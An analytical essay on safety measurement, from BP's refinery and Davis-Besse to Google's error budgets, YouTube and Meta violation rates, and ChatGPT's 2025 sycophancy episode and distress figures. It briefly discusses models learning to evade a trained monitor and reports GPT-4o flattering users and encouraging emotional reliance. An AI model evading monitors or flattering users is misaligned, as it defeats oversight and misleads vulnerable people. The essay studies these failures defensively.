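The refinery's managers watched its injury rate more closely than any other measure. The US Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that the rate in 2004 was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the sector average. Yet three people died in accidents there that year. Injury rates mostly reflect common events such as falls and strained backs, so a refinery can have a low rate even when the alarms on a tower full of fuel are badly maintained.

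A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. A company can reduce injuries with handrails and protective boots, but these would not stop a tower from overflowing.

BP had better warnings of the explosion than the injury rate. In most of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years, the liquid level or pressure had been abnormally high, but BP had not investigated these start-ups as near misses. The unit had also released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. These deviations involved the same equipment and the same kind of failure as the explosion.

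The Chemical Safety Board recommended a new standard for measuring process safety, and the American Petroleum Institute published one in 2010, known as Recommended Practice 754. It sorts indicators into four tiers:

| Tier | What companies count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of material with serious consequences | A leak that causes a death, or one above a set quantity within an hour |
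| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A smaller leak that causes a minor injury |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A tower filled above its safe limit, or a relief valve that opens |
| 4 | Weaknesses in how the plant is run | Overdue inspections of critical equipment |

The indicators range from Tier 1, the most lagging, to Tier 4, the most leading. Under the standard, companies publish figures for Tiers 1 and 2, which use common definitions so that outsiders can compare them. Companies define most Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators separately for each site, because a refinery and a chemical plant have different weak points, and use them internally. Outsiders therefore see only the events that have already got past the safeguards.

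The published rate is the number of events per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. Hours worked are a convenient denominator but not a very good one, because a company could lower its rate by hiring more office staff while its towers leaked as often as before. Flights and critical hours measure exposure to the hazard much more directly.

An AI developer that combines all policy violations into one count risks repeating BP's mistake. Most violations might be rude replies or medical advice that goes slightly too far. If a new model halves these, the overall violation rate will fall sharply even if the model's agents probe outside systems twice as often. The developer could instead sort agent problems into tiers, from actual harm, to actions that a safeguard blocked, to overdue tests of the safeguards.

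### Do minor events predict major ones?

The idea that small deviations warn of serious accidents goes back at least to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 that caused minor injuries and 300 that caused none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the number of no-injury accidents would also reduce the number of major injuries. Heinrich's original records no longer exist, so nobody can check his ratio, and even an accurate ratio wouldn't prove that the three kinds of accident rise and fall together.

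Fatal airline accidents are so rare that analysts track other events instead, but the National Research Council noted that nobody had proved any of these events to be precursors. Even changes in the rate of non-fatal accidents had not been shown to predict changes in the rate of fatal ones. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Barnett and Wang, 2000) found that among large US airlines in the 1990s, those with more non-fatal incidents tended, if anything, to have a lower risk of passenger deaths.

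A plausible reason is that careful airlines record more incidents. There were also so few fatal crashes that a single one could change an airline's ranking. Barnett and Wang's result is therefore weak evidence that incidents are harmless, but it is a good reason not to choose an airline by its incident count.

The rarity of accidents also limits what the National Research Council's objection can prove. Suppose a country has two fatal airline accidents a year, and a new procedure halves the rate. Analysts would need about 25 years of data from before the change and another 25 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With so few accidents, they could easily miss a real link between incidents and accidents.

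It is easier to test whether minor incidents predict deaths in industries where more deaths occur. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), Yorio and Moore used records from more than 25,000 US mining sites and found that sites with more minor incidents were more likely to have a death in later years. This supports using minor incidents to decide which sites to inspect. It does not show that preventing minor incidents would prevent deaths, because both might result from another factor, such as poor management.

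*Accident Versus Near Miss Causation* (Wright and van der Schaaf, 2004) tested whether near misses and accidents on British railways share causes. The study sorted causes into 21 types and compared how often each appeared in near misses, events that caused damage, and events that caused injury or death. Only 3 types differed significantly. This is qualified support for common causes, since a modest sample can miss real differences and investigators may look for familiar causes whatever the outcome.

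Shared causes are not enough to produce a disaster either. The National Research Council points out that accidents rarely have a single cause and usually follow a sequence of malfunctions and mistakes. A modern jet should not crash after an engine failure at take-off if the pilot responds correctly and quickly. Reducing engine failures would help, but so would studying how successful crews responded, and a count of engine failures doesn't include that information.

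The evidence favours treating minor events as warnings when one or two further failures could plausibly turn them into the feared accident, as with an overfilled tower but not a twisted ankle. For an AI agent, attempts to reach systems outside its task are a better warning of a break-in than its total number of rule violations. As with the rising rates in OpenAI's training run, the developer would still need to know how often such attempts increase without an incident following.

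### Indicators that stay green

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining kept the reactor's high-pressure coolant from bursting out. The plant's performance indicators were green at the time. None measured corrosion of the lid, and a slow leak doesn't cause shutdowns until something breaks.

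Green results are so common that they carry little information. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2006 that fewer than 1% of the indicator results reported over the previous five years were not green. This could mean that the plants were very safe or that the thresholds were too loose, and the indicators alone can't show which.

Even for the risk it does measure, the shutdown indicator is not very sensitive. Suppose a reactor's true rate of unplanned shutdowns quadruples from 0.5 to 2 per 7,000 critical hours. The indicator leaves green only if the reactor has at least four shutdowns in 7,000 hours. By the Poisson formula for random events, the chance of this is only about 14%, so the indicator would usually stay green. Lowering the threshold so that two shutdowns turned the indicator white would catch about 59% of such years, but it would also turn about 9% of healthy reactor-years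 white.

The NRC replies that it always meant the indicators to be used alongside inspections, which are partly intended to find what the indicators miss. After Davis-Besse, the agency also gave more attention to safety culture, including whether managers follow up on signs of trouble. This is a reasonable defence of the process as a whole, though inspectors had also failed to recognise the corrosion in time.

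People can also keep an indicator green without making anything safer. Another NRC indicator has counted unplanned changes in reactor power of more than 20%, but only those that begin less than 72 hours after the plant discovers a problem. A manager who can safely wait until the fourth day can therefore keep a change out of the count. The cut-off is reasonable because a change that staff have had three days to plan carries less risk than a hurried one, but any such cut-off rewards people for timing their actions to avoid being counted.

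Counting manual shutdowns creates a worse temptation, because an operator who hesitates to press the button for the sake of the statistics could turn a minor fault into an accident. Some in the industry raised this concern when the process began. The NRC tried an alternative version of the indicator but continued to count manual shutdowns. If it had left them out, operators could have kept an automatic shutdown out of the statistics by pressing the button just before it happened.

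Aviation reduces gaming by collecting reports through an agency that cannot punish the reporter, and by using flight recorders, which capture deviations whether or not anyone reports them. Neither method is perfect, but few pilots can falsify both. If reports of unstable approaches fell while the recorders showed no improvement, an airline would know that its crews were reporting a smaller share of them.

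Monitoring of AI systems can be gamed even when no manager is dishonest. If a developer trains a model to avoid a monitor's flags, the model may learn to break the rules in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and the detected violation rate will fall even if the true rate does not. One safeguard is to keep a second monitor out of training and compare the two. If the training monitor's flags fall by 90% and the second monitor's stay level, the developer has probably taught the model to evade the training monitor.

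## Online services: Google's error budgets and the violation rates of YouTube and Meta

Websites and apps handle so many requests that the companies running them can measure failure continuously and decide in advance how much to accept. Google does this with error budgets, the original failure budgets. YouTube, which Google owns, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, measure how often people view content that breaks the company's rules, which is closer to measuring an AI system's rule violations. Their public reports give these rates but set no limit on them.

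### A budget of failed requests

A service level objective is a target for how often a service should work over a stated period. Engineers choose something to measure, usually the share of requests that succeed, and set a target such as 99.9% over 30 days. The error budget is the remaining 0.1%. If the service receives 1 million requests in that time, up to 1,000 can fail.

Google's engineers don't aim for 100% reliability, which O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls "the wrong reliability target for basically everything", with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. Someone whose phone loses its signal twice a day won't notice whether a website works 99.99% or 100% of the time. Every new feature also carries some risk of failure, so a team allowed no failures could release almost nothing. Developers who want to release features and engineers who want stability can use the error budget,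 a single number, to settle their arguments.

### What happens when the budget runs out

The number only settles arguments if both sides have agreed what follows from it. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, sets out terms for an imaginary online game:

| What happens | What the team does |
|---|---|
| The service meets its objective | Releases new versions as usual |
| The service exceeds its budget for the previous four weeks | Halts all changes except security fixes and the most urgent repairs until the service meets its objective again |
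| One incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget | Writes a review of the incident with at least one top-priority action to address the root cause |
| One type of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget | Makes fixing it a top priority in the next quarter's plan |
| People disagree about the calculation or the response | Asks the chief technology officer to decide |

Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so freezing them removes the largest source of new failures and gives the team time to fix old ones. Thurgood stresses that the freeze is not a punishment.

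The team must also put reliability work ahead of new features if its own bug or mistake used up the budget, but not if a company-wide network failure did. The same requirement applies if the team wrongly classified some failures as harmless and counting them would have exceeded the budget. Without that rule, a team could protect its budget by relabelling failures.

Engineers can respond before the error budget runs out. Google Cloud describes one team's escalation steps, which begin with automated alerts to the reliability engineers. If they can't protect the objective alone, they ask the developers for help. If the 30-day budget runs out and nobody has found the root cause, the reliability engineers block releases.

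GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, has a similar system. Its *Engineering Error Budgets* sets a target of 99.95% over 28 days, which allows about 20 minutes of failure. A product group that exceeds that allowance must put reliability ahead of new features, unless it has almost no traffic. After three months in a row over budget, it may face further restrictions.

Groups at GitLab can also apply for temporary exceptions, which need approval from senior managers in both product and infrastructure. One group received a target of 99.79%, or about 85 minutes of failure, so that it could concentrate on long-term work. A budget is less binding if managers can quadruple it, but GitLab records the reason for each exception and a review date, which makes it harder for an exception to become permanent unnoticed.

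### From a fixed threshold to a burn rate

Engineers need to hear about a serious problem while there is still some error budget left. Google judges alert rules by four measures: precision, recall, detection time and reset time. Precision and recall are applied here to significant events, meaning those that use a large part of the budget. Detection time is how long the alert takes to arrive, and reset time is how long it continues after someone has fixed the problem.

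A service with an objective of 99.9% over 30 days would use its whole error budget in a total outage of 43 minutes. The simplest rule sends an alert when the failure rate over the last ten minutes reaches 0.1%. This detects a total outage in 0.6 seconds, but it also sends an alert when the service has used as little as 0.02% of its monthly budget.

Averaging over 36 hours improves precision, because the service must use 5% of its budget before the alert fires. The alert still detects a total outage in about two minutes. However, even a short outage keeps the 36-hour average high, so the alert can continue for another day and a half after the outage ends, and engineers may ignore it when something else goes wrong.

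Another way to filter out brief problems is to alert only if the failure rate stays above 0.1% for a full hour. Google advises against this because a total outage then takes as long to detect as a failure rate of 0.2%. By the time the alert arrives, the outage has used 140% of the month's error budget. The timer also restarts whenever the service recovers, so a service could have repeated five-minute total outages all day without triggering an alert, although each one uses almost 12% of the budget.

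A better rule uses the burn rate. If the service fails 1% of requests instead of the planned 0.1%, its burn rate is 10 and the 30-day budget lasts three days. But one threshold isn't enough to catch both sudden and slow failures. If an engineer sets an alert for a burn rate of 36 over one hour, which corresponds to using 5% of the budget in that hour, a service with a steady burn rate of 35 would never trigger it and would exhaust its budget in less than a day.

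### Where the figure of 14.4 comes from

Google recommends several alert thresholds. The most urgent alert pages the engineer on duty if the service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in one hour.

Suppose the service receives 1,000 requests an hour, or 720,000 in 30 days. Its budget is 720 failures, an average of one an hour. Two per cent of 720 is 14.4, so the threshold is 14.4 failures in an hour that should have had one. The general formula is:

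burn rate = share of budget used × hours in the budget period ÷ hours in the alert window

For 2% of the budget in one hour, this gives 0.02 × 720 ÷ 1 = 14.4. A service that continued at this rate would use up its budget in 50 hours. The formula includes neither the amount of traffic nor the objective. A service with an objective of 99% would have the same threshold of 14.4 but reach it at a failure rate of 14.4% rather than 1.44%.

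The same formula gives the other recommended thresholds. Crossing a less urgent one creates a ticket, which an engineer can deal with on the next working day.

| Budget used | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Failure rate for a 99.9% objective | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 1.44% | Page |
| 5% | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 0.6% | Page |
| 10% | 24 hours | 2 hours | 3 | 0.3% | Ticket |
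| 10% | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 0.1% | Ticket |

An alert fires only if the burn rate exceeds the threshold over both windows. The long window shows that the problem has used enough of the budget to matter, and the short window, a twelfth as long, shows that it is still happening. If 15% of requests fail for ten minutes, the one-hour average crosses the first threshold after about five minutes and the alert starts. When the failures stop, the five-minute average falls below the threshold within another five minutes and the alert ends. With the one-hour window alone, the alert would continue for most of an hour.

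The designs compare as follows for a service with a 99.9% objective:

| Alert rule | Precision | Recall | Time to detect a total outage | Reset time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% failures over 10 minutes | Low | Good | 0.6 seconds | About 10 minutes |
| 0.1% failures over 36 hours | Better | Good | 2 minutes 10 seconds | Up to 36 hours |
| Above 0.1% for a full hour | Better | Poor | 1 hour | About a minute |
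| Burn rate of 36 over 1 hour | Good | Low | About 2 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Several burn rates, one window each | Good | Good | 52 seconds | Up to 3 days |
| Several burn rates, paired windows | Good | Good | 52 seconds | 5 minutes for the fastest alert, up to 6 hours for the slowest |

Paired windows are the best of these designs, but they require four burn rates and eight windows. Google therefore advises companies with many services to use the same settings for all of them. A severe failure can also cross several thresholds at once, so the software has to suppress duplicate alerts.

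These settings don't suit every objective. If a service only has to work 90% of the time, a total outage uses 1.4% of its budget in an hour, so the most urgent alert can never fire. An objective of 99.999% allows 26 seconds of total outage a month, which is too short for anyone to respond to an alert. Engineers can protect such a service only by making a total outage very unlikely. For example, they can release a new version to 1% of users first. If that version fails completely, the budget lasts 43 minutes instead of 26 seconds.

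### Services with little traffic

The method works badly when a service receives few requests, because one failure can look like a major outage. With 10 requests an hour and an objective of 99.9%, the budget is about seven failures in 30 days. A single failure makes the hourly failure rate 10%, which is a burn rate of 100. (Google's chapter gives 1,000, apparently by mistake, since 10% is 100 times 0.1%.) The failure uses 14% of the 30-day budget and triggers an immediate page to an engineer, even if the cause was a brief, one-off network fault.

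If each request matters a great deal, an organisation may want to investigate every failure, but an alert triggered by a failure comes too late to prevent it. An AI agent that carries out only a few high-stakes actions a day would pose the same problem.

Google suggests several remedies, all with drawbacks. Engineers can send artificial requests to the service to obtain more data, but these cover only a small part of what real users do and can hide real failures. Suppose engineers add 990 artificial requests an hour to the 10 real ones, and a fault blocks all the real requests but none of the artificial ones. The combined failure rate is 1%, which is a burn rate of 10. The one-hour alert would not fire, and the six-hour alert would take more than three and a half hours to fire. Until then, every real user would see an error.

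Combining several small services into one group also produces more data. The services should share likely causes of failure, such as a common database, because otherwise one of them could fail completely without much effect on the group's total. Engineers can also change the product so that one failure matters less, for example by making the app retry automatically, or they can lower the objective if users would be just as happy.

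### How YouTube and Meta estimate violation rates

Software can usually detect a failed request, but a person often has to judge whether a video breaks a rule against harassment. People cannot watch everything on YouTube, so the company estimates its violation rate from a sample, much as hospitals estimate harm from a sample of patients' records.

YouTube measures violations by the violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos it should have removed. It sends a sample of viewed videos to reviewers, who decide whether each one breaks YouTube's rules. It then uses their decisions to estimate the rate for all views, with a 95% confidence interval. The rate excludes spam and livestreams, but includes livestreams that have since become ordinary videos.

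Meta's equivalent is prevalence, the estimated share of views on Facebook or Instagram that go to content breaking a particular rule. Meta also relies on people to label samples, and it reports a separate figure for each type of violation.

| Service and type of violation | Period | Estimated share of views |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, all types except spam | Last quarter of 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| YouTube, all types except spam | Last quarter of 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |
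| Facebook, adult nudity and sexual activity | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook, violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram, violent and graphic content | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.14–0.15% |

The YouTube figures come from Google's *Transparency Report* and the others from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Comparing the figures can't show which company is better at removing harmful content, because the companies have different rules and host different kinds of content.

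Views are a good denominator for measuring what people see. A violating video with a million views adds a million times as much to the rate as one with a single view, but each adds only one to a count of removed videos. Removal counts, like incident counts, also rise when detection improves.

Even so, companies sometimes give regulators counts when asked about exposure. Singapore's online safety code calls for platforms to report how much harmful content users there encounter. YouTube's *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025) gives figures that include 445,908 flags from people in Singapore and 72,126 removed videos that had been uploaded there. Neither number measures exposure, because many viewers never flag anything and people in Singapore watch videos from all over the world.

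A rate based on views also depends on what counts as a view. In August 2026, YouTube began counting public views from a video's first frame in every format, according to MediaPost. Tubefilter (2026) gives the example of a video that would show 100,000 views under the new rule when it really had 80,000. If YouTube used such a count for its violation rate, and all the extra views went to acceptable videos, a rate of 0.085% would fall to 0.068% even though people saw just as much violating content. YouTube made the same change for Shorts, its short videos, in March 2025 but kept the old method for its transparency reports.

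### How accurate the estimates are

Measuring a low rate precisely takes a large sample. To estimate a rate of 0.085% to within 0.005 percentage points, a company would need a simple random sample of about 1.3 million views. That sample would contain around 1,100 violating views, but only one or two of a violation type that occurs once in a million views.

The confidence intervals cover only sampling uncertainty. YouTube acknowledges that they don't account for the quality of reviewers' decisions, which it checks separately. Reviewers' errors matter a great deal when violations are rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.08% and reviewers recognise every violation but also wrongly mark 1 in 2,000 acceptable videos as violations. The measured rate would be about 0.13%, and a larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

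In the third quarter of 2025, Meta's measured violation rates rose for nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes the company as attributing the increases largely to better training for reviewers and changes to their work, which affected how they labelled samples. If so, the earlier figures were probably too low. Meta could make such shifts easier to interpret by having reviewers label one quarter's sample under both the old and new procedures.

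Using AI for both enforcement and measurement could create a different error. Meta says large language models closed gaps in its enforcement and so reduced the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08%. If similar models also labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence, they could miss the same posts that enforcement missed, and the estimate would be too low. A developer that used one model both to block an AI system's violations and to count them would have the same problem.

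### Rates without a fixed response

Neither YouTube's explanation of its rate nor Meta's report includes a maximum rate or an action the company would take if the rate rose. The companies may have internal targets, but outsiders can't hold them to those. According to YugaTech's *YouTube intros violative view rate metric for transparency and content accountability*, a YouTube representative called the rate the best way to understand how harmful content affects viewers and to see where to improve when the company first published it in 2021. That description presents the rate as a guide for managers and doesn't commit them to any action.

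The lack of a fixed response matters most when a rate rises for several reasons in succession. At the end of 2024, violent and graphic content made up 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook. It rose to about 0.09% in early 2025, after Meta changed its content policies. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta attributed the rise to more people sharing violating content and to its efforts to remove fewer posts by mistake. Later that year Meta cited reviewer training as a reason, and in 2026 it cited real-world events. By the second quarter of 2026 the rate was 0.20–0.21%, roughly three times its level 18 months earlier.

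Each explanation may be correct, and part of the increase probably comes from a change in measurement. But a company with an error budget would have decided beforehand how large an increase required action, whatever the explanation. Meta could judge each increase after seeing it, which makes it easier to accept a gradual rise that the company might have rejected if it had happened all at once.

Meta has good reasons not to copy Google's policy exactly. Google can stop most new outages by halting its own changes, but Meta can't stop people from posting footage of a war. It might do better to assign more reviewers or recommend unverified footage less widely. A public limit would also give Meta a reason to weaken its rules or remove too many posts. Meta has begun to publish the share of its enforcement actions that were correct, which is a partial check on excessive removal. This share averaged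 about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

The published rates also arrive too slowly for burn-rate alerts. YouTube combines reviews from a whole quarter, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) announced a move from quarterly to half-yearly publication, although the data still cover individual quarters. If the violation rate were ten times its usual level for one day, a quarterly figure of 0.085% would rise only to about 0.093%. To respond within hours, a platform would need a faster measure, such as a classifier's flag rate, with regular human labels to correct it.

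YouTube applies something like an error budget to video creators. A creator's first violation usually brings a warning, and further violations bring strikes. The first strike suspends uploading for one week, the second suspends it for two, and a third within 90 days closes the channel. YouTube can also close a channel after a single case of severe abuse. Creators therefore know roughly what penalty each violation will bring, while the public knows less about how YouTube responds to its own violation rate.

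### Who defines a violation, and what an average hides

The most common criticism of these rates is that companies write the rules they measure themselves against. The Verge Today's *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat* points out that YouTube still allows some obviously troubling videos, which therefore don't count as violations. A company could halve its violation rate by permitting half of what it used to forbid. Stricter rules raise the rate, as happened to a slight degree when YouTube tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025.

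The criticism is right about what the rate means, but the rate is still useful. Because reviewers label a random sample, the estimate includes violating videos that YouTube's systems failed to catch, which a count of removals would leave out. When a company changed its rules, it could calculate the rate under both the old and new ones, so that outsiders could tell a change in behaviour from a change in definition. Independent reviewers could also check a sample of the labels, although the company would still choose the rules.

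An average also doesn't show how severe the violations are. YouTube's overall rate counts a view of mild nudity the same as a view of terrorist propaganda, so it could fall while the worst content became more common. Meta's separate figures for each type of violation are more informative, but a single category can still include both a street fight and a killing.

For some material, a company should not ignore individual cases even if the violation rate is within a tolerated limit. YouTube reports videos containing child sexual abuse imagery to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which works with the police. Measuring the rate still helps the company find out how much its systems miss.

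It is harder to see whether violating views are concentrated among a few users than how severe the violations are. Suppose people watch 30 videos a day and 0.085% of views go to violating videos. If these views are spread evenly, each person sees about nine violating videos a year. If they all belong to 1% of users, those users see about 930 a year, or more than two a day, and everyone else sees none. The rate is the same in both cases, but the second could do far more harm to a vulnerable teenager. YouTube publishes the number of removed videos in each range of view counts, the highest being more than 10,000. These figures show how widely removed videos spread, but not whether the same people kept seeing violating videos.

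Error budgets can also hide concentrated failures. GitLab gives an example in which one part of a service responds too slowly to 500 of 1,000 requests and another to 9,000 of 99,000. Fixing the second part saves more of the budget, so a team that looked only at the total would start there. Customers who depend on the first part would still get slow responses half the time. Google partly avoids this by setting different objectives for different kinds of request, such as 99.99% for logging in and 99% for tasks whose failure users would barely notice. YouTube and Meta could publish separate violation rates for teenagers, or for the 1% of users who see the most violating content.

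## ChatGPT in 2025 and 2026: flattery and users in distress

Reviewers can identify a video that broke one of YouTube's rules much more easily than the reply in which a chatbot became too flattering or began to encourage a lonely person to depend on it. OpenAI has had both problems with ChatGPT. It released a flattering model partly because its tests measured what users liked, and users liked being flattered. Its figures on users in distress are more informative, but people can easily mistake them for failure rates.

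### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a slight change in how it usually responded could affect many decisions, although no law would treat one excessive compliment as an incident.

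The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

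| Evidence | What OpenAI looked at | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance and personality, on prepared datasets | Generally good results |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff's impressions after talking to the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
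| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No measure of sycophancy |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the Model Spec, the company's public rules for how its models should behave, already discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Spec had an entire section on sycophancy. But OpenAI did not measure how often the model broke this rule. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

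The A/B test could not fill that gap. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used ratings to judge the result. Users may rate a model higher because it is more useful or because it is more flattering, and the test could not distinguish between the two. Testing more users would only have measured their approval more precisely. Google's engineers limit the damage from a bad release by giving it to 1% of users first, but this works only if they measure what goes wrong.

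OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' unease, but released it because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight, since testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine, and their complaints were mostly about tone and style. But staff could have investigated the concern before deciding, by comparing a few hundred pairs of old and new replies specifically for flattery.

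OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI has not described any threshold for the rollback, so it seems to have relied on judgement.

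The rollback was fast, but it followed widespread complaints that the model was flattering people and even supporting delusions (VentureBeat, 2025). The problem was obvious to anyone who opened the app. A subtler change, or one that users enjoyed without finding it ridiculous, might have lasted much longer.

Willison (2025), who blogs about AI, compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain models early.

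### Three numbers about users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often conversations involve psychosis or mania, suicide or self-harm, or emotional reliance on ChatGPT, and how well an updated GPT-5 handled difficult examples. Absolute failure rates in real use came later, in Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026.

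| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users with possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages with possible signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Compliance on hard test cases, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Compliance on hard test cases, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Failures per 100,000 replies in real use, GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 | 12.6 |
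| Failures per 100,000 replies in real use, GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 32.1 |

The shares of users and messages measure how often the situation arises, not how well ChatGPT responds. The Decoder calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, the shares of users amount to about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million each for suicide and emotional reliance. Some people belong to more than one group.

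They are also so rare that they are hard to measure, because a few wrong labels can greatly inflate the estimate, as with YouTube's violation rate. OpenAI warns that its figures may change materially as its methods and users change.

The compliance rates come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each category, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to produce bad replies. OpenAI says these error rates do not represent ordinary use, so multiplying the 9% failure rate on suicide and self-harm by 1.2 million people would not give the number of people ChatGPT fails each week.

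Compliance is also judged against OpenAI's own definitions by an automated grader. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. That is a real improvement, though it looks smaller than the rise in compliance from 27% to 92%, which compares the new model with a different predecessor.

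OpenAI initially gave only relative improvements for real use. It estimated that non-compliant replies had fallen by 65% for psychosis and mania, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance. A 65% fall could take the share of non-compliant replies from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%, which would call for very different levels of concern.

The later figures from Williams and colleagues are much more useful, and less reassuring. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, unsafe replies about self-harm seem to have become slightly rarer and replies that reinforce delusions slightly more common, but chance could explain both changes. Replies that encourage emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, which chance can't plausibly explain. A change in users or in the product could have contributed to this increase, as well as the new model.

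Dividing the failure rates by the shares of messages does not reliably show how often ChatGPT fails when someone is in distress, because the numbers come from different periods, models and definitions. A model can also encourage dependence in someone who has shown no sign of it. The calculation gives about 7% for suicide and self-harm (3.7 failures for every 50 relevant messages), but an impossible 107% for emotional reliance. OpenAI could publish the actual failure rate by grading replies to a random sample of the conversations it identifies as sensitive.

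### The figures since then

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week but gives no new estimate of how many are in distress. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

Most of the newer figures come from tests. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting level, so that could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. In October, Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reported that newer models had followed OpenAI's policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. The 99%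 figure is not evidence of progress from the 91% of 2025, because the tests differ.

Independent tests support the claim of improvement, with exceptions. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 model variants from several companies. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in fiction or roleplay. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) describes a study in which ChatGPT's health product triggered crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans for self-harm.

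Digital Trends also cites a Wall Street Journal count of deaths linked to long ChatGPT conversations, including at least seven suicides, and at least 13 lawsuits over GPT-4o. These cases deserve investigation, and a transcript may show that the model behaved terribly, but the cases alone cannot show how much ChatGPT changes the risk of suicide. More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them would die even if the chatbot had no effect, and others may be alive because it persuaded them to get help.

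Cases can also remain hidden. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about a 29-year-old woman who did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend about her suicidal thoughts. The people around someone in that position can't report that a chatbot is responding badly. The developer may be able to see from its data that bad replies have become more common, which is evidence of greater danger even if the developer can't link any one reply to a death.

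### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Tests of hard cases are a poor guide to whether failures will become more or less common after a release. Williams and colleagues examined 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one GPT-5 model and the next. Hard test cases predicted the direction of the change correctly in 7 of them, about what chance would give. A method called deployment simulation predicted it correctly in 12.

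Deployment simulation works as follows:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations and removes information that identifies the users.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
5. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, which gives a predicted rate for each.
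6. After the release, OpenAI applies the same grading to real conversations and compares the results with its predictions.

The prompts have the same mix of topics as real use, including homework, gossip and despair. They also give models few signs of a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labeled 5.1% of the simulated conversations and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with about 99% to 100% of conventional tests.

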